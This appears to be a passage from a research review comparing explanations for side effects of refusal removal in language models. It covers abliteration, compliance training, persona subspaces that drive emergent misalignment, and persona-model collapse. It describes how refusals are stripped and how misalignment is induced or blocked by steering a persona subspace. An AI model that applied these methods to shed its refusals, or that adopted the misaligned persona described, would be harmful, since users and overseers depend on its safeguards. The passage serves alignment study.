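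A change of persona can remove refusals, but abliteration can remove them without changing the persona, because it deletes the refusal signal itself. Compliance training rewards compliance however the model achieves it. The model can learn to comply by weakening its refusal signal or by adopting a more compliant persona, which could bring other traits with it.

Zhong and Li also compared the refusal direction with the assistant axis, a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. The cosines were −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. By the overlap formula with r·x = 2, deleting the refusal direction would move Llama by only 0.24 and Qwen by only 0.12 along this axis, both towards the assistant. This comparison gives little sign that abliteration would push a model out of its usual character.

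### Blocking a persona during training

The strongest evidence that a persona causes emergent misalignment comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026). A subspace is a small group of directions taken together. To find this one, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, lay in largely the same subspace, most of which was unrelated to writing style.

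Nadaf fixed this subspace before training any model on bad advice, then tested the effects of blocking it and adding it. After training on bad advice, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Blocking the subspace throughout training reduced this to 0.0 per cent, whereas blocking a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any training on bad advice, raised misalignment from zero to 45.4 per cent while nearly all the answers stayed coherent, whereas a random addition of equal strength had no effect.

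Removing the disposition after training was much harder. Blocking the subspace while an already misaligned model wrote its answers eliminated only about 36 per cent of the misalignment. Three edits to the weights also left the disposition in place. After one of them, misaligned tendencies were at least as easy to bring back as before, and about 97 per cent of the persona signal had re-formed inside the space the edit was meant to clear. All three edits translated the subspace into weights in the same way, so another method might succeed.

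One edit to the weights is enough to remove most refusals. A persona may be much harder to change with this kind of edit, which is another reason to doubt that abliteration works by changing the model's persona.

The blocking experiment also stopped the model from giving reckless advice on the subject it was trained on, which was the narrow behaviour the training was supposed to teach. This is an important weakness because Nadaf cannot tell whether blocking removed a misaligned persona or the model's ability to portray any bad character. The results also come from a single model.

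Another of Nadaf's tests gave the persona explanation weaker support. If the model infers a character from its training examples, insecure code should cause more misalignment than the same code presented as teaching material. The first step of training on insecure code did push the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version. But by the end of training the difference had disappeared or reversed, with misalignment of 1.8 to 5.2 per cent after insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the teaching version.

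### Whether the model loses its ability to keep characters apart

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) offer a rival explanation. They suggest that harmful training damages the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters, so that it can no longer distinguish them clearly or play any of them consistently. They call this persona-model collapse.

Four large models answered 30 moral questions in the role of each of 100 characters, ten times per character, giving each answer as a rating from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73 per cent of its answers, up from 19 per cent before. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48 per cent, which is more than half the increase that insecure code produced.

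The models also became less consistent. A score for how closely a character's repeated answers agreed fell by 75 per cent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 per cent after training on secure code. General damage doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's results, because the model showed no detectable loss on MMLU, its open-ended answers remained coherent, and it made no mistakes in 300 trials of a simple task that required the same kind of one-digit answer.

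When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models' ratings for care and fairness dropped. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept those ratings high, so a simple switch to playing a villain explains their answers poorly.

They also measured how many directions the differences between 1,000 characters spread across inside Qwen3-235B. In the final layer, this number was 10.5 per cent lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Shifting all the characters equally towards a darker one would not have changed the number. However, the extra drop averaged only half a percentage point across all the layers. Qwen3 also became much less coherent after either kind of training, which made it a poor model for distinguishing collapse from ordinary damage.

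Costa and Vicente accept that collapse and a shift of persona can happen together. Across repeated answers, a model that has taken on a new persona should respond in a new but consistent way, while one that has collapsed and can no longer maintain a persona should respond erratically.

### Which explanation fits abliteration

If overlap is the cause, the size of each trait's shift should depend on the angle between that trait's direction and the deleted one. The internal shifts should mostly be small, their signs could vary between models, and a better-targeted edit should reduce them. If a new persona is the cause, related traits should shift together in a way that fits a recognisable character.

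The results from abliterated models fit overlap better than a change of persona. Fafuła's two models both became more optimistic, but only one became more confident. Gemma-2-9B still denied being conscious after the edit and did not make more false statements. The edit made Gemma-3-27B better at noticing injected concepts but worse at recognising planted words. No single persona accounts for these mixed changes. Overlap also predicts the smaller loss on TruthfulQA with an optimised direction. However, none of the abliteration experiments in the table measured hostility, so they would have missed one of the clearest signs of a bad persona.

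Persona-model collapse fits abliteration worse still, because the abliterated models' repeated stock forecasts were no less stable than the originals'.

Overlap is compatible with the uniform losses on TruthfulQA, although it also allows for gains. In all four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, harmlessness and honesty belonged to the same group of directions. If chat training usually arranges them this way, deleting refusal would shift truthfulness the same way in most models.

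The large changes in behaviour could still come from small internal changes, since a tiny shift can reverse a close choice. Similarly, the jump in Gemma's detection of injected concepts may come from a lower threshold for saying yes.

A more serious problem is that overlap can explain almost any result after the fact. A proper test would be to measure t·r and r·x in an original model, predict the sign and size of each trait's change, and only then edit the model. Ong and colleagues came closest to this with steering, and found that similarity between directions predicted side effects poorly. Random directions should hardly overlap with anything, yet deleting them removed much of some models' ability to tell planted words from their own, which also counts against the simple formula. Overlap is still the better explanation for abliteration, but probably only in a broad form that includes how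 later layers process the disturbance. Some of the reported changes may also be effects that any edit would produce.

### Which explanation fits compliance training

A change of persona is a more plausible cause when the model learns from examples, because examples carry information about who would write them. Nghiem and colleagues tracked their seven trait directions while training four models on different sets of examples, including insecure code, bad medical advice, school arithmetic and a set that taught compliance. A single pattern, in which readings for harmlessness and helpfulness fell and readings for power-seeking rose, accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variation between runs. A change of persona would produce this kind of joint movement, and it remained the main pattern after the researchers corrected for overlap between the trait directions.

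Readings that move together do not by themselves show that a model has acquired a bad character. Training Llama and Gemma on arithmetic moved their readings in nearly the same direction as training them on bad medical advice, but less far. Nghiem and colleagues also trained the models on either reckless or sensible answers about extreme sports. The sensible answers moved Llama's readings 72 per cent as far as the reckless ones did. But each of the four models gave misaligned answers at most 0.46 per cent of the time after training on the sensible set, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 per cent after the reckless one.

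The compliance set provides the most direct evidence about removing refusals by training. It consisted mostly of harmless material, with a small share of harmful requests that the model learned to answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B never gave more than 6 per cent misaligned answers during this training, and Llama-3.1-8B exceeded that level at no more than three of 39 checkpoints. Mistral-7B exceeded it repeatedly, but also did so at nine checkpoints when trained on arithmetic, so compliance may not have been the cause. A set with a larger share of harmful answers might have had a stronger effect.

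The narrow faults of the helpful-only GPT-4o also fit a limited version of the persona explanation. Examples in which an assistant openly does what the user asks suggest an obliging character more than a malicious one, while examples in which it deceives or endangers the user suggest a worse character. If the persona explanation is right, the effects of compliance training should therefore depend heavily on the examples used. Abliteration gives the model no examples from which to infer a character.

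Overlap between refusal and other behaviours may still contribute when training is used to remove refusals. Qwen2.5-7B lost about as many TruthfulQA points after reward training as after abliteration. This is easier to explain if both methods weakened something that refusal and truthful answers share than if reward training had also given the model a new persona.
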